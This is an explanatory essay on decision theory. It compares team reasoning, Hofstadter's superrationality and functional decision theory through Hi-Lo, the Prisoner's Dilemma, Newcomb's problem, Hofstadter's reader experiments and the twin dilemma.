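# Team reasoning compared with superrationality and functional decision theory

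## Two games and the question they raise

Team reasoning, superrationality and functional decision theory are three accounts of how a person should choose when the result also depends on somebody else's choice. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed team reasoning, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented functional decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, and it is closely related to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The standard rule in game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, is best-response reasoning, in which you form a view of what the other person will do and then pick whatever is best for you given that view. Supporters of the three accounts think that people who reason alike, or who belong together, should sometimes choose differently. Two small games show why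 someone would want such a theory.

### Hi-Lo

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every profile, which is a combination of one choice per player. Payoffs measure how much each player wants each outcome, all things considered, so they already reflect any kindness or spite the players feel.

In Hi-Lo, Ann and Bob each choose Hi or Lo without talking to each other. Suppose they have lost each other at a railway station with two obvious places to wait, one warm and one cold. They most want to end up in the same place, and both would prefer to meet in the warm one. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

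| | Bob chooses Hi | Bob chooses Lo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann chooses Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann's best response to Hi is Hi, since 2 is more than 0, and her best response to Lo is Lo, since 1 is more than 0. The same holds for Bob. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Hi-Lo therefore has one equilibrium in which both choose Hi and another in which both choose Lo.

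The game also has a third equilibrium, as Karpus and Gold (2016) point out in *Team Reasoning*. A player can leave the choice to chance, choosing Hi with some probability p and Lo otherwise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If Bob does this, Ann can expect 2p from Hi and 1 − p from Lo, which are equal when p is 1/3. So if both players choose Hi with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing, and this is an equilibrium. Each player then expects 2/3 of a point, less than they would get by both going to the cold waiting room.

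The mixed equilibrium matters more as a threshold than as something people might do. Ann should choose Hi if she thinks Bob's chance of choosing Hi is above one in three, and Lo if she thinks it is below. So she needs to estimate what Bob will do, and the question is what she can base that estimate on.

The usual answer in game theory is that she gets it from common knowledge. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, give the standard definition: a proposition is common knowledge in a group if it is true, everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose it is common knowledge between Ann and Bob what the payoffs are and that both are rational, in the sense that each maximises expected payoff given their beliefs. Ann can then infer that Bob will choose Hi if he thinks the chance of her choosing Hi is above one in three. Whether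 he thinks so depends on what he thinks she expects of him, which brings her back to the rule she started from. Each further level of "he knows that I know" adds another copy of the same conditional. These assumptions about payoffs and rationality are consistent with her expecting Hi and expecting him to expect it, and equally consistent with her expecting Lo and expecting him to expect that.

Gold and Sugden argue that, in the formal theory, both players' preference for Hi does not justify her choosing it, though most people think it obviously does. The theory defines a rational player as one who responds to her beliefs about her partner's choice, and their shared preference for Hi does not by itself give her reason to believe that her partner will choose it.

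Ann's ignorance of Bob's choice does not justify treating it as a coin toss. If she did treat it that way, Hi would be worth 1 to her and Lo 1/2, so she would choose Hi. Gold and Sugden accept this inference but reject its premise, since nothing in the common knowledge supports a probability of one half. The premise also leads to a contradiction. If treating a partner's choice as a coin toss were rational, Bob would do the same and choose Hi for certain, so his choice would not be a coin toss. Hi would still be the right answer after Ann corrected her belief, but that result depends on the probability she started with. Had she started by giving Bob a one-in-four chance of choosing Hi, the same steps would have led her to Lo.

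Gold and Sugden report that when experimenters run Hi-Lo games with neutral labels on the choices, the overwhelming majority of people pick the better one. Imperfect rationality can easily explain this, because most theories of it predict that players will lean towards the choice with the higher payoffs. But Gold and Sugden are bothered by having to appeal to a failure of rationality to explain success in such a transparent game.

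### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces this second game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it and added a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The encyclopedia has a gentler story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both like two caps better than one, and any cap better than none. Each decides separately whether to cooperate by handing their cap to the other or defect by keeping it.

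| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of the order of its payoffs. A lone defector gets the most, 5, followed by 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone cooperator. Writers usually also require mutual cooperation to give each player more than an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator, and here it does, with 3 against an average of 2.5.

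If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives her more in either case, which means it strictly dominates cooperating. If Bob cooperates with probability q, Ann's expected payoff is 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting and 3q from cooperating. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is at least 1 for any q. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

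So best-response reasoning does not settle what to choose in Hi-Lo, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives a firm answer, which many people dislike. In that game Ann does not have to form a view about her partner, which is where she got stuck at the station. She needs to know only her own payoffs, so common knowledge is unnecessary.

Making the players care about each other's payoffs can remove the dilemma from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't solve Hi-Lo. Suppose Ann and Bob each care about the sum of the two payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each now values mutual cooperation at 6, a mismatch at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Cooperating is now the dominant choice, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Hi-Lo, each now values a match on Hi at 4, a match on Lo at 2 and a mismatch at 0. These are the original payoffs doubled, so Ann faces the same problem as before. Karpus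 and Gold make this point about Hi-Lo to show that team reasoning has to be something other than a change in what people want.

People disagree about whether defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a mistake. Game theorists mostly say that it is not, and that rational individuals can sometimes produce a result that is bad for all of them. Gold and Sugden find other people divided, with some thinking it obvious that a rational player defects and others equally sure of the opposite. They describe the argument as a stand-off because each player can truly say both that defecting is best for "me" whatever the other does and that both defecting is not best for "us".

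But one can question an assumption in the calculation above without bringing in any "us". By using the same q on both lines, Ann assumed that Bob's chance of cooperating is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Should she assume this if Bob thinks very much as she does?

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued over that question mostly through a puzzle with only one player. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices, yours included, has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

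| | It predicted one box | It predicted both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates, because you get $1,000 more whichever column you are in. Yet almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, and almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million.

The conflict comes from two ways of calculating what an act is worth. Both weight each possible outcome by a probability, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that you perform the act, treating the act as evidence about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

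Causal decision theory counts only what an act would cause. The predictor has already acted, so your choice cannot change the chance that the million is there. Whatever that chance is, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the causal theorist takes both.

In simpler settings too, one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will land heads, but does not cause it to. Medical cases favour the causal side. If one underlying condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless pleasure, indulging is evidence of the illness, but abstaining will not make you any healthier. Few people would give up the pleasure because of that evidence.

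In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists have to explain why people who follow their advice end up poorer. They usually answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can even agree that, before the prediction, it would be rational to make yourself someone who takes one box, and still hold that taking both is rational when the time comes to choose. Some readers will accept this distinction and others will see it as a sign that something has gone wrong, and much of the later argument about functional decision theory depends on it.

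### Lewis's equivalence

The single-player puzzle bears on games because of Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, who argued that the two are one problem. He first rewrites the Prisoner's Dilemma in Newcomb's money. Each of two separated prisoners may take $1,000 or leave it. If a prisoner leaves it, the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. The payoffs are in the right order for a Prisoner's Dilemma, with taking the thousand as defection. Three facts then describe my situation, if I am one of the prisoners:

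1. I can take a thousand or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I do.
3. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts but replaces the third with the condition that I get the million if and only if somebody predicts that I will not take my thousand. Lewis argues that this replacement makes no difference. The prediction need not come before the choice. Early prediction is just a convenient way to make sure that my choice cannot influence it, and a simultaneous or later prediction would do if that still held. Nobody has to predict anything, either. It is enough that the million depends on the result of some process, and that this result could justify a prediction of what I do. The best such process would be to make a replica of me, put it in a replica of my predicament and see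 what it does. The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same predicament, namely you, my fellow prisoner, which brings back the third fact on the list.

Lewis argues that it is enough for you to be a rather bad replica of me. Let A be my confidence that the process gets me right if I take the thousand, and B my confidence that it gets me right if I leave it. On the evidential calculation, taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − A) × $1,000,000 and leaving it is worth B × $1,000,000, so leaving it is better when the average of A and B is more than 0.5005. The two theories therefore disagree as soon as I think you are slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to what I will do. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation to defect is proportionally much larger, and the players must be much more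 alike before the evidential theorist cooperates.

The simplest case is a perfect psychological twin, who Ann knows reasons exactly as she does. On the evidential calculation, she compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, because her twin will do whatever she does. On the causal calculation, she can't affect her twin's choice, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1.

Lewis took the causal side and thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are, and however certain they are that they will choose alike. His equivalence implies that whoever takes one box should cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner and that whoever takes both should defect, but it does not settle which answer is right. He also thought it meant that people could not avoid the issue by dismissing Newcomb's problem as too fantastic, because the same issue arises in Prisoner's Dilemmas,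 which he called "deplorably common in real life".

José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, arguing that players who are confident enough that they are alike can no longer take the two mismatched outcomes seriously, and so are not really in a Prisoner's Dilemma. His argument has some force for the perfect twin but much less for Lewis's own version, in which the partner's choice matches the player's only a little more often than chance and all four outcomes remain serious possibilities.

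Best-response reasoning in a game is causal decision theory applied to uncertainty about another person's choice. Each player treats the other's choice as a fact to estimate and respond to, and any similarity between them matters only if it helps with the estimate. On this view, Ann has no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if Bob is her perfect twin. In Hi-Lo, if she knows that Bob will do as she does, she knows that they will meet but not where. Lewis notes in a footnote that two people may be alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same irrationality. Ann and Bob may also have more in common than their way of thinking. They may be a couple, colleagues or members of one team, and see the problem as theirs jointly.

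Hofstadter's superrational player assumes that rational people in the same position will reach the same answer. The functional decision theorist treats the choice as the output of a procedure that the partner may also be running, and the team reasoner asks what the two of them should do. The three give different answers to the question of what each player may conclude when shared reasoning or membership in the same group links their choices.

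## How Hofstadter argues for superrationality

Hofstadter introduced superrationality in two *Scientific American* columns, published in June and September 1983. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints them with postscripts on the arguments they had started. Hofstadter disliked the standard conclusion that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, so he wrote to twenty friends asking them to play.

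Each friend was to reply with a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, and that letter would be their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were 3, 1, 5 and 0 as before, in dollars that the magazine would pay. Each player would get $57 if everybody sent C and $19 if everybody sent D. A lone defector would get $95.

Defecting still dominates. If k of the other nineteen players cooperate, a cooperator gets 3k dollars. A defector gets 5k from the cooperators and 1 from each of the remaining 19 − k, which comes to 19 + 4k. Defecting is therefore worth 19 + k dollars more, whatever k is. Hofstadter told his friends that defectors would always do better than cooperators, and that they should aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves. He still thought that they should all send C, for the following reasons:

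1. When reasoning alone settles a problem, everybody who reasons correctly about it reaches the same answer.
2. The twenty players face the same problem, they all reason correctly and rely on nothing else, and they know this about each other.
3. So all twenty will give the same answer, either C or D.
4. Each player therefore has only two outcomes to compare, everybody cooperating and everybody defecting.
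5. Each player gets $57 if everybody cooperates and $19 if everybody defects, so each should cooperate.

Kindness plays no part in this, since the superrational player wants the $57 for herself.

Others had argued from the symmetry of the game before Hofstadter. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, argued in the 1960s that the rational choice must be the same for two players in identical positions. That leaves only the two matched outcomes, and both players prefer the one in which they cooperate. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a similar argument in 1977. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) cites Davis and a 1981 article by Terence Horgan as earlier statements of the basic idea. Hofstadter named the idea and provided the examples that people still use to explain it.

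### Division sums and sealed envelopes

Most of Hofstadter's examples are meant to make plausible the premise that correct reasoning gives everyone the same answer to the same problem. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13 correctly, though neither has any influence on the other. Before she finishes, the girl can know that the correct method will give him the same answer it gives her. Hofstadter thinks that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, since otherwise its conclusion would be a matter of taste. If there is a valid argument for D, all twenty players will find it, and the same is true for C.

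He thinks it makes no difference if the other players have already answered. Suppose their nineteen letters are on the table in front of you in sealed envelopes. You can't change what is in them, but he thinks that is no reason to take the extra money and send D. Suppose the envelopes held other people's answers to the division sum instead. If you were about to seal your own answer, 49, and then found your mistake and changed it to 39, you would expect the envelopes to be full of 39s, even though the numbers inside had not changed. In the same way, a player who finds a better argument and switches from D to C should now expect the envelopes to hold Cs, because the other players could find that argument too.

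Hofstadter compares hoping to be the only defector to a problem about concerts. You and Jane have almost identical taste in music, and two concerts are on at the same time. You can't bear to miss one of them, so you hope that Jane will go to the other and tell you about it. Her report would be valuable because she hears music as you do, but for the same reason she will go to the concert you chose. The lone defector likewise wants the other players to be like him in general but to differ from him this time.

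To get this far, each player must be rational and must also count on the others to be rational, to count on everyone else to be rational, and so on. Hofstadter calls such reasoners superrational and defines them recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. This lets him avoid the regress of "she thinks he thinks she thinks" in which Ann and Bob got stuck at the station. A superrational player sees that the situation is symmetric, concludes that the rational choice must be the same for everyone, and asks which choice would be best for her if everyone made it.

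The comparison with arithmetic supports only part of this argument. The schoolgirl knows that a correct answer from the boy will match hers, but she does not use that fact to find her answer. The superrational player assumes that the answers will match and then works out what they are by asking which answer would be best for everyone to give. Someone who thinks that dominance settles the matter can agree that all the envelopes contain the same letter and conclude that the letter is D. Hofstadter says that the expectation of a match holds whether a player settles on C or D. So the choice between the letters has to come from comparing $57 with $19, and his critics deny that the players are entitled to make that comparison.

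### What the twenty friends did

Hofstadter expected most of his friends to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator received $3 from each of the other five cooperators, for a total of $15.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky described the choice as one between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and wanted to cooperate, but he defected because he reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist known for showing how well cooperation can do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner, who had written the magazine's mathematical column for many years, got lost in guesses about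 other people's guesses and defected with regret.

The cooperators were no more superrational than the defectors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan saw no way to predict the others, so he flipped a coin and cooperated because of the result.

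Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that everybody else went through the same mental process as he did, and noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. So he guessed that six or seven people would cooperate, calculated what he would earn against them, and defected. He had used his own mind as a sample of everyone else's, but then made the final calculation as if nobody else would make it. Any such calculation favors defecting, whatever the estimate, because defecting earns an extra 19 + k dollars.

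The trial is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound. Hofstadter's letter told the players that they were all very bright but not that everyone would rely on reasoning alone, and he later wished he had added a paragraph saying so. Without it, the players had little reason to think they were a superrational group, and they were not one. A defector who had switched to C would have received $18 instead of $43. At most, the result shows that being clever was not enough to make these twenty people superrational.

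### Choosing by die

Morgan's coin raises the question of whether superrational players might do better by choosing at random. Suppose two players both cooperate with probability p. Each gets 3 if both cooperate, which has probability p². Each is the lone defector, with a payoff of 5, with probability p(1 − p), and is equally often the lone cooperator, who gets 0. Both defect with probability (1 − p)², and then each gets 1. The expected payoff is

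3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

The slope of this expression is 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The payoff therefore rises all the way from 1, when both are sure to defect, to 3, when both are sure to cooperate. Two players who each flip a coin expect 2.25. (With a large enough temptation to defect, a mixture can do better than certain cooperation.)

There are also games in which a superrational player needs to roll a die. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends a telegram with their name on it, provided that nobody else does. They may not contact each other or agree to share the money. Nobody wins if all of them send a telegram or if none of them do, so no single choice works for everyone. But if they each roll a die to decide, they can all follow the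 same procedure and still act differently.

Suppose each of N players enters with probability p. The probability that exactly one enters is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). This is greatest at p = 1/N, where its derivative, N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), is zero. So twenty players should each roll a twenty-sided die and enter only if it lands on one chosen face. The chance that somebody wins is then about 38 per cent, and each player's own chance is a little under 2 per cent. As N grows, the chance of a winner falls towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

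A player whose roll goes against her may want to enter anyway, because otherwise she has no chance of winning. Hofstadter replies that a player who ignores the die never genuinely decided to abide by it, which seems to be a point about words.

Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted on the same rule gives a better answer. If she has good reason to enter after a bad roll, so does everyone else with a bad roll, and all twenty telegrams arrive.

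Hofstadter tried a similar game on his readers. His Luring Lottery offered a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could claim any number of entries by writing it on a postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column closely enough to count as players. If all of them had been superrational, each would have rolled a die with about 6,667 sides and sent a single entry only if it landed on one chosen side. There would have been a 22 per cent chance of no entries, but the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

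More than 2,000 postcards arrived. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number with far more digits than anyone could write out. Some readers sent definitions of numbers so large that Hofstadter could not tell which was the largest. He did not count even the people who asked for one entry as cooperators, and if all 10,000 had asked for one entry, the prize would have been $100. But a single request for a googolplex was enough to make the prize effectively zero, so the result is weak evidence of how many readers had understood him.

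### Wolf's Dilemma

Bob Wolf, a mathematician who had argued firmly for D, invented a game on which he and Hofstadter disagreed even more sharply. Twenty people from the same high-school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, everyone who didn't push gets nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push. Wolf said that he would push even if the other nineteen were logicians.

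Wolf's Dilemma is closer to Hi-Lo than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because refraining is the best response if everybody else refrains. It has one equilibrium in which everybody refrains and a worse one in which everybody pushes. Hofstadter says that people defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they hope the other player will choose differently, while they push in Wolf's Dilemma because they fear that somebody else will.

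A superrational player compares $1,000 with $100 and doesn't push the button. But Hofstadter saw that she might change her mind. If it occurs to her that one of the twenty players might hesitate, she wavers slightly. If she is typical, then probably all twenty are wavering, which makes it much more likely that somebody will push. So she wavers more, and assumes that everyone else does too, until pushing seems the only sensible thing to do. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt. It undermines cooperation through the same inference, from her own thoughts to everyone else's, that was supposed to produce it. He suspected that "amiable slowpokes" would do better at this game than sharp logicians.

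How much doubt it takes to justify pushing depends on the payoffs. Refraining is worth more on average than the $100 from pushing if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above one in ten. If they decide independently, each must be at least 89 per cent likely to refrain. A player who gives each of the others a 1 per cent chance of pushing can expect $826 from refraining, so she has no reason to waver and the doubt should die out. If pushing paid $900, the same 1 per cent would be enough to make her push, along with everyone who reasoned as she did. Hofstadter's avalanche is therefore not inevitable, but it becomes a danger when the safe option is nearly as good as the cooperative one, or when one waverer can spoil the result for a large group.

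Hofstadter also describes a grimmer version in which one waverer can't do this. Anyone who pushes has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and if N people refrain, each of them has a 1/N² chance of dying. With three refrainers the risk is 1/9 each, which is worse than pushing, but with four it falls to 1/16 and with twenty to 1/400. Refraining is therefore safer for any player who believes that at least three others will also refrain.

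### The fallacy of the twins

The economist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. He can accept that two rational players in the same position will choose alike. In his view, the mistake is to infer that Ann is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. She is choosing between C and D, and to find out which is rational she has to compare them while holding Bob's choice fixed, because her thinking about cooperating does not make him cooperate. D is better for her whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him, so they choose alike by both defecting. If Bob were bound to copy Ann, he would not be a second player with a choice of his own.

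Binmore (2006) takes the same view in *Why do people cooperate?*, where he asks what a game theorist can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or any other game, except look for the best reply to the other players' strategies. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) also gives a reason to doubt that reason leads to only one answer to a given problem. He treats reason purely as a way of avoiding inconsistent behaviour, so any consistent behaviour counts as rational. People who are rational in this sense need not all agree the way they must about division.

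Hofstadter's best reply is that Binmore keeps Bob's choice fixed while varying Ann's, and whether he may do so is the point in dispute. If Ann decides purely by argument, then supposing that she chooses C means supposing that the argument for C is better, in which case Bob chooses C too. Causal decision theorists and their rivals disagree about whether she may calculate this way, so Binmore's objection will mostly persuade people who already take the causal side.

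The reply works best for exact copies. Oesterheld imagines that the other nineteen players are atom-for-atom copies of you, deciding deterministically in identical surroundings. It is then impossible for you to defect while they cooperate, so you could never get the lone defector's payoff. Even so, the logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect against his own clone, though he hesitated about his mirror image. For twenty strangers who share only their rationality, the reply depends on the premise that there is one rational answer.

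Senci (2021), in *Revisitando críticamente nociones de similitud en la teoría de juegos comportamentales*, questions that premise. He also argues that symmetry only narrows the possibilities to the two matched outcomes, so the players need a further principle to choose the one that is better for everyone. He thinks this principle has no rational justification. But if Ann can treat both matched outcomes as open to her, self-interest is enough reason for her to prefer 3 to 1. The difficulty is whether she can, which is Binmore's objection again.

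Hofstadter became less sure of the premise. His friends followed the argument and granted it a curious kind of validity, but still rejected it. In the postscripts he wonders whether his faith in it is like believing a sentence that asserts its own truth, which one can consistently take to be true or false. He suggests that cooperation in a single round may be undecidable by existing logic and need a new axiom, and that the civilisations that adopt the axiom may outlive the others. This concedes a lot, because if rational people can consistently accept or reject the axiom, a player can't infer from the other players' rationality that they will answer as she does.

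### The charge of magical thinking

People also accuse superrational players of believing in magic, since "if I choose C, everyone will" sounds as though one choice could affect the others from a distance. Hofstadter expected this objection and blamed the word "choose", pointing out that schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is. He preferred to say that if reasoning leads me to C, it will lead the others there too, because I reason as they do. Similarly, two counties on opposite sides of a country may vote alike in election after election because their voters are alike, and nobody thinks one county controls the other.

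Senci, who criticizes both magical thinking and superrationality, distinguishes between them. Magical thinkers believe that the other player will pick whatever way of reasoning they pick. A superrational player believes only that if she reasons as rationality requires, any other fully rational player will reason the same way. So a superrational player who acts on a whim has no reason to expect others to share it. Morgan, for example, could not have inferred from his coin that anyone else would cooperate.

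### Players who are only probably alike

Real people are rarely copies of each other, and no one guarantees that they are rational. Oesterheld therefore starts from similarity and treats shared rationality as the special case in which the similarity is perfect. In his donation game, each of twenty participants can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but a lone defector gets $43. The organiser tells the participants that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

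Your own decision is then evidence about what the others will do. Cooperating costs you $5, and each additional cooperator earns you $2, so the evidential calculation favors cooperating if you expect at least three more of the other nineteen players to cooperate when you do than when you defect. You don't need to be certain how anyone will choose. A player who differs from you only in a childhood memory or the font of the letter will almost certainly choose as you do, but your decision is weaker evidence about players whose differences from you affect how they reason.

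Oesterheld argues that if you cooperate because of the superrational argument, your choice is evidence only about people who accept that argument. A player called Dennis also can't adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" and expect the others to follow it. They have no interest in favoring Dennis, and a player called Dana who reasoned as he did would exempt herself instead.

Information about the other players can also break the link between your choice and theirs. In one of his examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. You then learn almost nothing more about them from your own choice, so the argument for cooperating no longer applies. If every player hears a similar prediction, everyone defects, and the prediction comes true partly because people heard it. Oesterheld's solution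 is for players to act as they would have committed themselves to act before hearing the prediction, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory.

He thinks superrationality seldom matters between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about others than our own choices. He applies it to a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of agents we can never meet, some of whom reason as we do. If your choosing to cooperate makes each of a billion such agents 1 per cent more likely to do so, you can expect ten million more cooperators. Each agent would promote the others' values when this barely sets back its own. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little remains might promote art and science, while an art lover elsewhere relieves suffering. To get the full benefit, all of them should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

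Oesterheld calls this an extraordinary claim, and it needs assumptions about physics and about the values of distant strangers that the twenty-player game does not. Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what you do. He answers that such opposition can't be widespread, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. For n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two of them, which measures how much their choices vary together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). In a large population, the average link between agents can therefore be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

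He does not tie this to a single decision theory, and thinks it works in most theories that reject the causal view. In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between players who run the same procedure "subjunctive dependence."

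## How functional and updateless decision theory choose

Binmore objected to Hofstadter that Ann's thinking about cooperating does not make Bob cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but they think she should still cooperate if Bob is enough like her. On their account, a person makes a decision by working through a procedure that turns beliefs and goals into an action. Her decision settles the procedure's output everywhere it runs. So she should ask which output would lead to the best outcome, whereas causal and evidential decision theorists would ask about her act.

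### Calculators

Their main illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may have quite different designs, but if both work, both show 7336. Someone who sees one display can be almost sure what the other shows, although no signal passes between them. A cosmic ray might have struck one of the circuits, but a small chance of error only weakens the inference.

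Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. This means that both systems would behave differently if the function had a different output.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. But subjunctive dependence doesn't need a causal link, or even a shared cause. Calculators on Earth have a common history, but if aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same answers as ours.

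A mere correlation is different again. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because nothing links the two colours.

### The formula

Followers of all three theories imagine what the world would be like if they chose each available act, and then choose the act with the highest expected value. They disagree about how to imagine it:

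- An evidential decision theorist chooses the act a that maximises E(V | Obs = x, Act = a).
- A causal decision theorist chooses the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).
- A functional decision theorist chooses the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Yudkowsky and Soares write the functional rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The symbols have these meanings:

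- V is how much the agent values the outcome, and E is the expected value. "Argmax over a" means the act that makes the expression after it as large as possible.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- P is a probability distribution that represents her beliefs. It covers physical events and also the outputs of mathematical functions, so it includes a variable for 6288 + 1048, with nearly all the probability on 7336.
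- G is a graph, which is a set of arrows between the variables in P. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the one would change the other. In the causal theorist's graph the arrows stand for causes, while the functional theorist also has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence.
- do(…) is an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that lies downstream of it along the arrows, and leaves everything else alone.

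FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the formula. On the left it is the act the agent chooses, and on the right it names a variable in her model that stands for the output of the calculation she is doing. The definition isn't viciously circular, because she can have a name for the output without knowing its value. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

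The causal and functional rules therefore differ in only two respects. The causal agent imagines intervening on her physical act, while the functional agent imagines intervening on the output of her decision procedure. The causal agent also updates her probabilities on her observation x, while the functional agent uses x to determine which variable to set.

### The twin dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Ann and her perfect psychological twin are in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

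The causal and evidential theorists reason as they did with the smaller payoffs. The causal theorist defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, and each twin gets $1,000. The evidential theorist compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Her calculation requires her to give each act a nonzero probability. If she were certain that she would defect, the probability of an outcome given that she cooperates would be undefined, and she couldn't evaluate cooperating.

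A functional decision theorist goes through these steps:

1. Her model has a variable for the output of the procedure that she is running on the facts that she and her twin both have.
2. Her graph has an arrow from this variable to her own act and another to her twin's act.
3. She sets the variable to "cooperate". Both acts change with it, and she gets $1,000,000.
4. She sets it to "defect". Both acts change again, and she gets $1,000.
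5. Since $1,000,000 is better, the procedure's output is "cooperate".

If she foresees this and is almost certain that her twin will cooperate, why doesn't she defect and take the extra $1,000? Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same worry in Newcomb's problem, and their answer is that she can't hold her twin's act fixed while she imagines changing her own. She would defect only if the procedure gave a different output on these facts, and then her twin would defect too. They compare the causal theorist's way of imagining her defection to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

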